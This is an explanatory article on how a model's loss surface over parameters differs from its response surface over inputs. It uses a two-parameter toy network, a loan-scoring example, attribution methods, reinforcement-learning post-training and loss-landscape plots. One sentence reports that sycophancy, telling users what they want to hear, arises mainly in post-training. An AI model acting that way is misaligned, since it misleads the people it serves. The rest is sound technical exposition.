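# Explaining a model's loss surface and explaining its predictions

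## The model's output over inputs and its loss over parameters

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer measures how far the formula's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples, then changes the numbers a little at a time to reduce the error. Researchers who want to explain the trained model can study how its output changes as the input changes, or how its error changes as the adjustable numbers change. Most interpretability work does the first, for example to explain why a loan application got a low score. The second is relevant to how training produced this model and what further training would do to it.

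A model's output over inputs and its loss over parameters come from the same formula and are easy to confuse. An example small enough to check by hand shows that they differ.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable numbers in a model are its *parameters*, written together as θ. The *training data* are examples, here pairs of an input x and the output y that the model should give for x. For example, the model f(x) = abx has two parameters, a and b. It is the smallest neural network with a hidden layer. Its one hidden neuron multiplies the input by a, and the output neuron multiplies the result by b. In this example, the training data are the single pair x = 1, y = 1.

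The *loss* on one example is a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. A common choice is half the squared error, which here is ½(ab − 1)². The training loss is the average over all the examples. Petersen and Zech (2025) call this the empirical risk in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. If the data included a second pair, x = 1 and y = 3, no setting of a and b could fit both. The average loss would be lowest at ab = 2, where it equals ½.

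*Gradient descent* is the usual way to reduce the loss. It starts from an *initialisation*, a typically random first setting of the parameters. It then computes the slope of the loss in each parameter and subtracts that slope times a small positive number η, the *learning rate*, from the parameter. In the example the slopes are b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1), so one step replaces a with a + ηb(1 − ab) and b with b + ηa(1 − ab). If a and b both start at 0.1 and η = 0.1, the first step moves both to 0.1099, and the procedure repeats. Large models are mostly trained with a stochastic version, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of the data.

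A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. *Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from such a copy, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

### One formula, two functions

Write the model as f(x; θ), to show that its output depends on both the input and the parameters. The *response surface* is the function

x → f(x; θ), with θ fixed.

In *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017) use "response function" for what interpretability techniques have to explain. One of their tools, the partial dependence plot, shows how the output changes with one or two inputs while averaging out the others. For f(x) = abx, the response surface is a straight line through zero with slope ab.

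The *loss surface*, or loss landscape, is the function

θ → L(θ), with the data fixed.

In the example, the loss is L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², which gives a height above each point of the (a, b) plane. The input is no longer a variable, because the training data enter the formula as constants.

The two parameters affect the response surface only through their product. Every point with ab = 1 gives the same function, f(x) = x, so the models at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) agree on every input there could be. Any explanation that works from inputs and outputs must therefore come out identical for the two. (Someone who looked inside would see a difference: for x = 1 the hidden neuron has the value 1 in the first model and 10 in the second, and the last multiplication cancels it.)

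Real networks can compute the same function with many different parameter settings. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, warn that one cannot infer the size of a network's parameters from the function it computes. In their extreme case, the weights of the last layer are all zero, so the output is constant whatever the earlier layers contain. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, and ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes much of the flatness that researchers find at the bottom of loss surfaces to symmetries of this sort.

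### The shape of the example's loss surface

A *minimum* is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. It is a global minimum if no other point has a lower loss. In the example, the loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a hyperbola. Both parameters are positive on one branch and negative on the other, and each branch is the floor of a long valley in the loss surface.

Both slopes are also zero at the origin, where the loss is ½, but the origin is not a minimum. If both parameters change together, with a = b = t, the loss is ½(t² − 1)², which falls as t moves away from zero. If they change in opposite directions, with a = t and b = −t, the loss is ½(t² + 1)², which rises. A point with zero slope from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a *saddle point*.

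The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the slope changes from place to place. In the example, its rows are (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. At the origin they are −1, for the direction in which the loss falls, and +1, for the direction in which it rises. On the curve of minima, one eigenvalue is zero because moving along the curve does not change the loss. The other is positive and much larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

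A *basin* is a connected region of parameters with low loss, meaning loss no higher than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.02, the low-loss parameters are those with ab between 0.8 and 1.2, which form two separate strips, one around each branch. At a threshold of ½, the strips are just wide enough to touch at the saddle.

### Where training ends depends on where it began

Let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small and the path becomes a smooth curve, known as *gradient flow*:

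da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies this pair of equations, with a general target s in place of 1. It derives them from larger networks whose neurons only multiply and add. From suitable starting weights, such a network splits into independent copies of the two-parameter system, one for each pattern linking inputs to outputs in the data. So the example also describes how some larger networks learn, although it lacks the nonlinear activation functions of practical networks.

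Now follow the quantity a² − b² along the path. Its rate of change is 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt), which is 2ab(1 − ab) − 2ab(1 − ab), or zero. Whatever value a² − b² has at initialisation, it keeps. Call that value c. Training can then only slide along the hyperbola a² − b² = c until it meets the curve ab = 1. Putting b = 1/a into the first equation gives a⁴ − ca² − 1 = 0, and hence

a² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)).

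*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) derives this end point for a general target. Training that starts at (0.1, 0.1) has c = 0 and ends at (1, 1). Training that starts at (2, 0) has c = 4, so a² = 4.236, and it ends near (2.06, 0.49). The table gives three more starting points.

| Start | a² − b² | End | Function at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) | f(x) = x |
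| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | f(x) = x |
| (0, 2) | −4 | (0.49, 2.06) | f(x) = x |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | f(x) = x |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | f(x) = 0 |

Four of the five runs finish with the same function and zero loss, but at four different points in parameter space. Because their outputs are identical, one needs the parameters to tell which run produced which model, and even these give only part of a run's history. From (2.06, 0.49), one can compute c = 4 and recover the hyperbola, but not the exact start, because a run that began further along it, at (2.01, 0.2), would have finished at the same point.

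In the last row, training converges to the saddle, where the loss is ½. This happens only when it starts on the line a = −b, which Wendin and Altafini identify as the boundary between starts with positive and negative c. If the parameters are moved even slightly off the line, they descend into one of the valleys.

The starting function does not determine how training proceeds either. The model outputs zero for every input at both the origin and (2, 0). At the origin both slopes are zero, so training never begins, but at (2, 0) the slope in b is −2, and the product ab reaches 0.99 after about 1.1 units of time. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), where the model fits the data slightly better, ab takes about 4.6 units to reach 0.99.

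### How long the record lasts

Only the idealised flow conserves a² − b² exactly. Each step of finite size multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², which is slightly below one when the learning rate η is small. Starting from (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the quantity falls from 4 to about 3.94 and the run ends near (2.04, 0.49), so the idealisation introduces little error for this problem.

The end point also depends on other features of the training procedure, such as the learning rates. If the two parameters have different learning rates, the conserved quantity changes. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives the general form, which for this example is η_b·a² − η_a·b². If a learns four times as fast as b, training from (0.1, 0.1) leads to about (1.41, 0.71) instead of (1, 1). The end point alone is not enough to separate the effect of the initialisation from that of the learning rates.

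Some training procedures erase information about where a run started. Practitioners often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, such as α(a² + b²). Berner and colleagues point out that the best setting then depends on the parameters themselves as well as on the function. Under gradient flow with this penalty, a² − b² decays as e^(−4αt). After long enough training, every run that reaches the positive valley ends at the same point, where a = b, regardless of where it started.

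Larger networks have more conservation laws of this kind. Wendin and Altafini simulate a five-layer linear network with 198 parameters, and its gradient flow has 84 of them.

### The same freedom in a language model

A *language model* takes a text, split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for each possible next token. The loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 1.39 if it was a quarter. Here x is the text, f(x; θ) is the list of probabilities, and θ may contain billions of numbers.

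Researchers compare two such lists using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For probabilities p and q, it is the sum over all tokens of p·log(p/q). It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of comparison. With two possible tokens, if p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is 0.51, and swapping p and q gives 0.37. Its average over many texts measures how much two models' predictions differ, regardless of how far apart their parameters are.

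Most current language models are transformers, networks built around *attention heads*. For each token, an attention head scores the tokens available to it and brings in information from them in proportion to the scores. To compute a score, it multiplies one token's representation by a "query" matrix and the other's by a "key" matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. The score depends on the two matrices only through their product, so multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 and its key matrix by 0.1 changes no output, just like the earlier step from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

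In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled trained models in this way, the largest with 1.1 billion parameters. Kim checked that the predictions stayed the same, but the slopes of the loss changed. Engineers sometimes rank attention heads by the size of these slopes to remove the least important ones. For one sentiment classifier, Kim ranked the heads in two rescaled versions with identical predictions and removed 22 heads from each. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. This was the largest accuracy gap in 14 such comparisons, and the rescaling was deliberate. Eight public checkpoints needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices. Still, the result is evidence against treating every difference between parameters as meaningful, because some differences reflect only an arbitrary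 scale set by the initialisation or by whoever last compressed the model.

Training conserves a² − b² in the example, but it does not necessarily conserve a quantity for each of these rescalings. Saxe and colleagues use Noether's theorem, a result from physics that connects symmetries with conservation laws, to trace the conserved quantity in the example to the symmetry between a and b. For neural networks in general, this connection holds only under certain conditions. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives these conditions for several architectures, including multi-head attention.

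### Whose surface it is

Petersen and Zech define the loss landscape by the architecture (the form of the network before its parameters are chosen), the training sample and the loss function, so a trained model does not, strictly speaking, have a loss surface of its own. Changing any of the three changes the surface. Replacing the model abx with wx, which can express the same functions, makes the loss ½(w − 1)², a parabola with a single minimum and no saddle. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error |ab − 1| leaves the minima in place but turns the rounded valley floor into a crease. Changing the target from y = 1 to y = 2 moves the curve of minima to ab = 2.

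The trained model is one point on this surface. Researchers usually use "a model's loss surface" to mean how the loss changes near that point, when the parameters move slightly from their trained values. In this looser sense, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have different loss surfaces, although both are points on the same overall surface.

Fine-tuning both models on the new target, y = 2 for x = 1, makes the difference visible in their outputs. Both initially output 1. After one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the model that began at (1, 1) outputs 1.21, which is closer to the target, while the model that began at (10, 0.1) outputs about 11.

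## What an explanation of each surface can answer

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two features, income x₁ (+1 if high, −1 if low) and postcode x₂ (+1 for a rich district, −1 for a poor one). The model is f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has set both weights to ½. An applicant with a high income who lives in a poor district scores ½ − ½ = 0. The applicant may want to know why the score is 0, while the bank's engineers may want to know why the model uses postcodes at all. The response surface is enough to answer the applicant's question, but not the engineers' question.

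### Explaining a prediction

Methods for explaining predictions keep the parameters fixed. Most of them change the input and watch the output.

A partial dependence plot averages out the other features. To draw it for postcode, we set every applicant's postcode to −1 and average the scores, then do the same with +1. If half the applicants have high incomes, the average rises from −½ to ½.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) shows which features matter near one input. It alters the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one. Alterations closer to the original count more in the fit. The loan model is already linear, so LIME would just recover its two weights.

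SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) shows how much each feature moved this output away from the average. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. While a feature is missing, SHAP averages the output over that feature's possible values. The average score is 0, and for our applicant the high income adds ½ and the postcode subtracts ½.

A saliency map shows which small changes to the input would change the output most. For an image classifier, it plots the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend attribution methods like this one for debugging and first audits, but warn that different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

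Circuit analysis tries to find the steps by which a network turns its input into its output. Researchers pick out the attention heads, neurons or other parts that seem to carry out these steps, then switch them off or replace their activity to see whether the output changes as expected. This can distinguish two models that compute the same outputs in different ways, which SHAP cannot do. The results are usually partial. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind a single token, and that an experiment can confirm one pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour. Circuit analysis also describes a single setting of the parameters, regardless of how that setting arose.

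### Two histories for one model

There are at least two ways in which the bank's model could have ended up with a weight of ½ on postcode.

In one possible training set, income and postcode always agree, and the target is their shared value. The output then depends only on w₁ + w₂, and the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The loss has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount. Training from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), while training from (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2). A model that starts at (1, 0) already fits the data, so its weights don't change.

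In another possible training set, income and postcode vary independently, and the target is their average. The loss is now ½[(w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)²], which has a single minimum at (½, ½). With a small enough learning rate, training reaches it from every starting point.

Both histories produce the same function, and here even the same parameters, so every method above gives the same explanation for both. The engineers need to know which one happened. With the first training set, the weight on postcode came from the starting point, and a model that ignores postcodes would have fitted the data equally well. With the second, the data determine the weight, and removing postcodes would raise the loss.

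*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a real case with a similar gap. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Partial dependence or SHAP could have revealed this pattern, but the reason for it was in the training data. Patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that made their risk look low.

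The loss surface would not have been enough here either. It would have shown that predicting a lower risk for patients with asthma fits these data better, but seeing why required knowing how the hospital treated its patients.

### Transparency, opacity and a science of training

Lipton distinguishes three levels of model transparency. A person may be able to work through the whole model, give each part an intuitive meaning, or understand the learning algorithm. The loss surface is relevant to the third level, called *algorithmic transparency*. Lipton argues that for linear models we know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets, but that for deep networks we can do neither. Linearity alone does not guarantee a unique solution, however. The loan model is linear, but its first training set gives it a whole line of solutions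 because the two features match in every example.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why it produces a given output from a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot tell how its parameters resulted from its training data. To find out what causes each kind, one can take a small model that everyone considers transparent, add one property, and see whether the model becomes opaque.

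Size alone is enough to cause inference-opacity, since nobody can follow a decision tree with a million branches, but it is not enough to cause training-opacity. A naive Bayes classifier predicts from how often each feature occurs with each answer, so anyone can recompute a parameter by counting examples, however many parameters there are. Training on small batches in an order that affects the result can cause training-opacity without inference-opacity. A two-parameter model trained this way can be easy to read, but if nobody kept the order of the batches, nobody can explain how it got its values. Neither nonlinearity nor the use of continuous numbers causes either kind of opacity by itself.

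A thought experiment separates explaining a model's loss surface from explaining its predictions. By an enormous fluke, a random initialisation could produce exactly the parameters that another network reached through training. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, although one of them has no training history.

Training-opacity therefore has two sources, which need different remedies. One is lost records, which better record-keeping would prevent. The other is that training a large model involves far too many updates for anyone to follow, even with complete records.

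Two related terms are *how-opacity*, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and *what-opacity*, which concerns what it picked up from the data. Researchers can work on one without the other. For instance, particle physicists can flatten the distribution of a quantity such as a particle's mass in their data and see how far a classifier's accuracy falls. They learn whether the classifier relied on mass, but not how training made it do so.

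Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build a research programme on this distinction. They accept that asking why a model did X on input Y is useful, for example to a company that has to comply with regulations, but they consider it scientifically limited. They would rather ask why the model developed the behaviour, and they propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

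- *Predicting training* means forecasting a property of the model before the run finishes, and ideally before it starts. Developers can already do this fairly well for the loss of a language model, given its size and computing budget. They cannot yet forecast which particular passages a large model will memorise.
- *Intervening on training* means noticing that a run is heading somewhere bad and redirecting it, for example by changing the mix of data before the model has memorised sensitive text.
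- *Designing training* means choosing the properties first and then building a procedure that reliably produces them. Suppose an image generator should depict women in each profession as often as official employment statistics report. Matching those rates in the training images does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

They add that none of these abilities proves understanding, because one can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it.

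The best example Biderman and colleagues give for studying training is a case where doing so corrected an explanation of a finished model. Some neurons in image classifiers respond only to one class, such as one kind of animal, and researchers hoped that these neurons would make networks understandable. Later experiments showed that the neurons harmed performance, and further work found that they were left over from an early stage of training. Biderman and colleagues also cite findings that saliency maps can look plausible for a network with random weights. If an explanation looks just as good before training, it is weak evidence of what the network learned.

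### Dividing the loss among the input features

Some methods are easy to mistake for explanations of the loss surface because they explain the loss, but they keep the parameters fixed. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the SHAP procedure to a model's average loss. In the version that *xplainfi* (2026) implements, the value of a set of features is how much better the model performs with those features than with none. The procedure averages out the features that aren't in the set. A feature's SAGE value is its average contribution across these sets. Twenty features have over a million possible sets, so in practice software only samples them.

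Loss-based SHAP divides up the loss on each example separately. Its average is similar to SAGE but takes more computation, according to *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), which introduced SAGE. Permutation importance, which is simpler than either, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the loss rises.

Suppose the bank trained its model on the data in which income and postcode always agree. It then collects new data in which they vary independently and only income predicts the target. On the new data, the loss is ½ with no features, ⅛ with income alone, ⅝ with postcode alone and ¼ with both. Adding postcode raises the loss by ⅛ whether it is added before or after income, so its SAGE value is −⅛. The table compares this with the other measures and with the slopes of the loss surface at the trained weights.

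| Measure | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, for the applicant who scored 0 | ½ | −½ |
| SAGE, training data | ¼ | ¼ |
| SAGE, new data | ⅜ | −⅛ |
| Permutation importance, training data | ¼ | ¼ |
| Permutation importance, new data | ½ | 0 |
| Slope of the loss in the feature's weight, training data | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the loss in the feature's weight, new data | −½ | ½ |

SAGE detects that postcode hurts the model on the new data. Permutation importance misses this, because shuffling only replaces one uninformative postcode with another. Neither method is a safe way to decide which features to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points to cases where Shapley values are a poor guide to selecting features.

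On the training data, both slopes are zero because training has finished, although both features have SAGE values of ¼. The results differ because SAGE measures the effect of removing a feature from the input, while a slope measures the effect of moving a parameter. SAGE shows which features a finished model's accuracy depends on. Running it on a series of checkpoints could show how the model's reliance on postcode grew, but each value would still describe one fixed setting of the parameters, and the results would not include the slopes that moved the model from one checkpoint to the next.

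### One surface, many paths

You can't work out how a model learned from its predictions alone, as the bank's two training sets show. The loss surface alone isn't enough either, because learning also depends on the optimiser, the order of the data and the starting point, which mattered on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Two optimisers can reach different weights from the same starting point on the same surface. Suppose that, in the training set where the features agree, postcode is coded as ±2 instead of ±1. The slope in w₂ is now twice the slope in w₁, so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves w₂ twice as fast and ends at (0.2, 0.4), where postcode supplies 80% of each score on the training data. Adam, which engineers often use for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its slopes. Here it moves both weights equally and ends at (⅓, ⅓), where postcode supplies two thirds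 of each score.

The order of the data can affect where training ends. Suppose the model is wx and there are two examples with x = 1, with targets 1 and 3. The average loss is lowest at w = 2. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one step on each example with a learning rate of 0.5. If the target 1 comes first, w goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If the target 3 comes first, w goes to 1.5 and then to 1.25. More passes with a shrinking learning rate would bring the two runs together here, but in a large network an early difference can lead them into different valleys.

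Explaining a particular training run requires at least the initialisation, the optimiser and the data order, as well as the loss surface. The loss surface alone can show which models training could have reached and whether one of them fits the data better than the others.

One might object that the two surfaces cannot really be separate, because the loss is computed from the model's outputs. Written out, with ℓ for the loss on one example and n for the number of examples, it is

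L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

As the objection says, anyone who knew the response surface at every θ could work out the whole loss surface, but someone explaining a trained model has only one θ. The response surface at that θ, together with the training data, gives the height of the loss surface at that point but not its slope, which depends on how the outputs change as the parameters change. That is why the same fine-tuning step had such different effects on the models abx at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although their outputs had been identical.

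The loss surface does not determine the model's predictions for inputs outside the training data either, because the training loss depends only on outputs for the training inputs. When income and postcode always agree in the training data, the weights (½, ½) and (1, 0) both have zero loss, but our applicant scores 0 with the first pair and 1 with the second.

### Missing records and several phases of training

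The methods need different kinds of access to a model. LIME and SHAP need only a way to send it inputs and read its outputs. Circuit analysis needs its internal activations, and saliency maps need its gradients. Computing the training loss around the trained parameters requires those parameters, the training data and the loss function, and tracing the path of training requires checkpoints. Outsiders rarely have all of these for a commercial model, which is why Biderman and colleagues emphasize models whose developers release checkpoints and data. Researchers who lack the training data can compute the loss on other text, but this gives a different surface, though it may resemble the one the model was trained on.

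Language models raise a further difficulty because developers train them in phases. *Pretraining* minimises the next-token loss on a huge collection of text. *Post-training* then uses smaller datasets and other objectives, often including rewards for good answers. Each phase has its own loss surface, and the point where one phase stops is the initialisation of the next. If an engineer plots the pretraining loss around a finished chat model, the plot can be correct even though post-training may never have used that loss.

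The earlier phases still constrain what the later ones can do. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which changing the base model, the prompts or the reward changed how often post-training reached its goal. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from the pretrained model, so that post-training mostly redistributes probability among answers the model could already give. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

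p₀ · e^(r/β),

where p₀ is its old probability, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the right answer rises to about 0.45. An answer that started at zero would stay there whatever its reward.

The training stage to examine depends on the behaviour. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that social biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues trace sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, mainly to post-training.

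Post-training with rewards also commonly makes a model's answers less varied. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) explains this by how an update on one example affects the model's outputs on others. The effect depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients, which measure how the output on each example changes with the parameters. If the model represents different examples similarly, an update on one also changes its outputs on many others. Tomihari shows that updates can then systematically raise the model's confidence. Studying the pretraining loss or the finished model's outputs would not provide this explanation of learning.

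### When the model produces its own training data

In *reinforcement learning*, a model (called a *policy*) acts, receives rewards and trains on the record of its own actions. Every update changes how the policy acts, and therefore the data for the next update. The loss surface is defined for fixed data, so it changes too.

The *reward surface*, which *Cliff Diving* (2022) defines as a policy's expected total reward as a function of its parameters, does stay in place, because its height at each point already accounts for what the policy at that point would do. But many algorithms do not climb it directly. The widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of actions and uses it to improve a substitute objective that limits the gain from changing each action's probability. When *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) plotted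 both surfaces for control tasks, they looked strikingly different. A plot of the reward surface may therefore show little about the slopes that training followed.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles the changing data by explaining one round at a time. The batch is fixed within a round, so the method can estimate how each recorded action contributed to the update. The most harmful records tended to have badly wrong estimates of how good the action was. In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, some were poor moves that the training procedure had rated as better than average. The method finds errors inside a round, but it leaves out how an action can affect what the policy tries in later rounds. Work on influence across rounds, such as *RL-IF* (2026), is very recent.

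*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that even the question "what if the model had not learned from this action?" has two meanings. It can mean replaying the rest of the record unchanged, or letting the altered model act again and collect new data. The two give the same answer when the dataset is fixed.

A policy that chooses between two levers shows how they can differ. In Rege's version, a reward raises the log-odds of the lever just pulled by the learning rate divided by the probability of having pulled it. Suppose both levers always give a reward of 1, the policy starts at 50:50 and the learning rate is 0.5. The policy pulls lever A twice, which raises its probability of choosing A to 0.73 and then to 0.84. Cancelling the learning from the first pull and replaying the second as it happened gives a final probability of 0.73, a drop of 0.11. If the policy instead chooses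 its second pull afresh after the same cancellation, it may well pull B, and the expected final probability is 0.50. Without the cancellation, that expectation would have been 0.70, so the drop is 0.20.

Rege also gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs, and proves that replaying cannot, in general, recover the second effect. Recorded data are enough in the special case where the model affects its future data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original model had some chance of doing whatever the altered one would do. Post-training a language model may come close to this if the prompts come from a fixed list and a fixed program checks the answers, but not if staff keep writing new prompts in response to the model's mistakes and nobody records how they chose them.

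## Drawing slices through the loss surface

The loss surface of the model abx can be drawn in full because the model has only two parameters. A network with a million parameters has a loss surface over a million dimensions, and a picture can show only one or two of them. Researchers therefore choose a line or a plane through parameter space, compute the loss at points on it and plot the results. Some papers call these pictures projections. In *FuNNscope*, Doknic and Möller (2022) prefer "slices", because each plotted height is the loss at a point that lies on the plane, just as an MRI image shows the densities in one plane of the brain.

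### The line from start to finish

The simplest slice needs only the initial parameters θ₀ and the final parameters θ₁. One computes

L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁)

for values of α between 0 and 1. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, used this line to look for obstacles that training might have had to overcome. An ordinary plot of loss over time can't settle this. If the loss stays level for a while, the parameters could be crossing flat ground, oscillating around a minimum or working their way around a barrier.

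They tried seven models, including image classifiers and a recurrent language model, and found no serious obstacle on most of the lines. For one classifier they computed the loss at 200 points along the line, then at 200 more in its first hundredth and 200 in its last hundredth, and still found no obstacle. A convolutional network had a low barrier near the start. A generative image model had a second minimum with high loss on its line, but a plot of the training path showed that the path stayed far from that minimum.

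Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that the model abx reproduces the typical curve. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the loss falls by only 0.03 in the first tenth because the start is close to the saddle at the origin. It falls by 0.07 in the sixth tenth and reaches zero at the end without rising along the way.

They concluded that these tasks were relatively easy to optimise, but noted that they had only looked at models that performed very well. Later work did not support the broader conclusion. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed the result for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. In larger, more modern settings, the loss stayed high along most of the line and fell only near the end. There was no barrier between the initial parameters and the eventual solution, but soon after training began, one appeared between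 the current parameters and that solution.

In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, initialisation, optimiser and architecture, and compared the loss along the interpolation line with final performance. The shape of this loss curve did not indicate how test accuracy changed, and they doubt that a barrier in it is necessarily related to how well optimisation went.

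The two-parameter example shows how a plot along the straight line can miss a difficulty in training. If training starts at (0.1, −0.09) instead of (0.1, 0.1), it again ends very near (1, 1), and the loss again falls all the way along the line. But the parameters first drift towards the saddle, and ab takes about 7.6 units of time to reach 0.99 instead of 4.6. The plot doesn't show this delay because its horizontal axis measures distance along a line that training did not follow.

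### A plane of random directions

To look around a trained model θ*, one can draw two random directions δ and η, each a list of numbers as long as θ*, and plot

L(θ* + αδ + βη)

over a grid of values of α and β. The directions need rescaling first. Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.005 for the model at (1, 1) and to 0.5 for the model at (10, 0.1), although the two compute the same function. The second model would look far more sensitive just because one of its weights is small. The same problem arises in networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. One can multiply a layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the output.

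Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, proposed *filter normalisation* to deal with this. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of an ordinary layer. For each filter j in each layer i, the method replaces the random numbers d with

(dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Every filter then moves in proportion to its own size. In the example each filter is a single weight, so one possible direction is (1, 1) for the first model and (10, 0.1) for the second. A step of α = 0.1 takes them to (1.1, 1.1) and (11, 0.11). Both now have ab = 1.21 and a loss of 0.022, so the two pictures agree.

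Li and colleagues showed that the scale of a network's weights can change how wide a valley looks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192. Along the line between the two solutions, the small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. When they added a penalty on large weights, the small-batch valley became the narrower one, although small batches gave better test results both times. Small batches mean more updates per pass through the data, so the penalty had more chances to shrink the weights, and a network with smaller weights looks more sensitive to changes of a given size. In filter-normalised plots, the difference in width was much smaller, and the sharper-looking solutions had higher test error. This is a correlation among a handful of networks,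 but the normalisation removed the effect of scale that had reversed the comparison.

Each point in such a picture requires computing the loss over the whole dataset. A line with 41 points takes 41 passes through the data, and a 41 × 41 grid takes 1,681. Li and colleagues trained their networks for 300 passes, so a grid of that size would need more passes than training did, though each pass takes less computation because it computes no gradients. Using a random subset of the data reduces the computation but produces a slightly different surface.

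### Depth, skip connections and a later check

The best-known pictures in Li and colleagues' paper compare networks with and without *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output so signals can bypass the layer. They trained residual networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, then trained the same networks with the skip connections removed. The surface around the trained model stayed smooth with skip connections, but without them it went from nearly convex (bowl-shaped) to chaotic as depth increased, and test performance dropped sharply at the depth where it became chaotic. Li and colleagues took this as part of the reason very deep networks need skip connections. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) reported a similar but milder effect in a small network trained on 1,024 digits, after adding connections straight to the output layer.

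Li, Li and Zhan (2024), in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, checked the code behind the chaotic pictures and trained similar networks. Their 110-layer network without skip connections had an accuracy of 10.09% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so a plot around it did not show the loss near a working solution. The 56-layer version reached 87.01%. Its surface was also chaotic, but almost only where the loss was above 2.30, the loss from guessing among ten classes. Losses in the plots could reach 100,000, and a logarithmic scale made the variation visible.

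The failure of the 110-layer network supports the claim that depth without skip connections makes training harder. The pictures are weaker evidence for why, because training may never have had to cross the rugged regions where the model does worse than guessing.

### What a random plane misses

Li, Li and Zhan also measured the angle between random directions and the direction of steepest descent, and it was always between about 89.75 and 90.25 degrees. The typical deviation from a right angle is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. It is about 0.09 degrees for a network with 395,000 parameters and 0.0007 degrees for one with 7 billion. A random slice is therefore almost perpendicular to the direction that training would follow.

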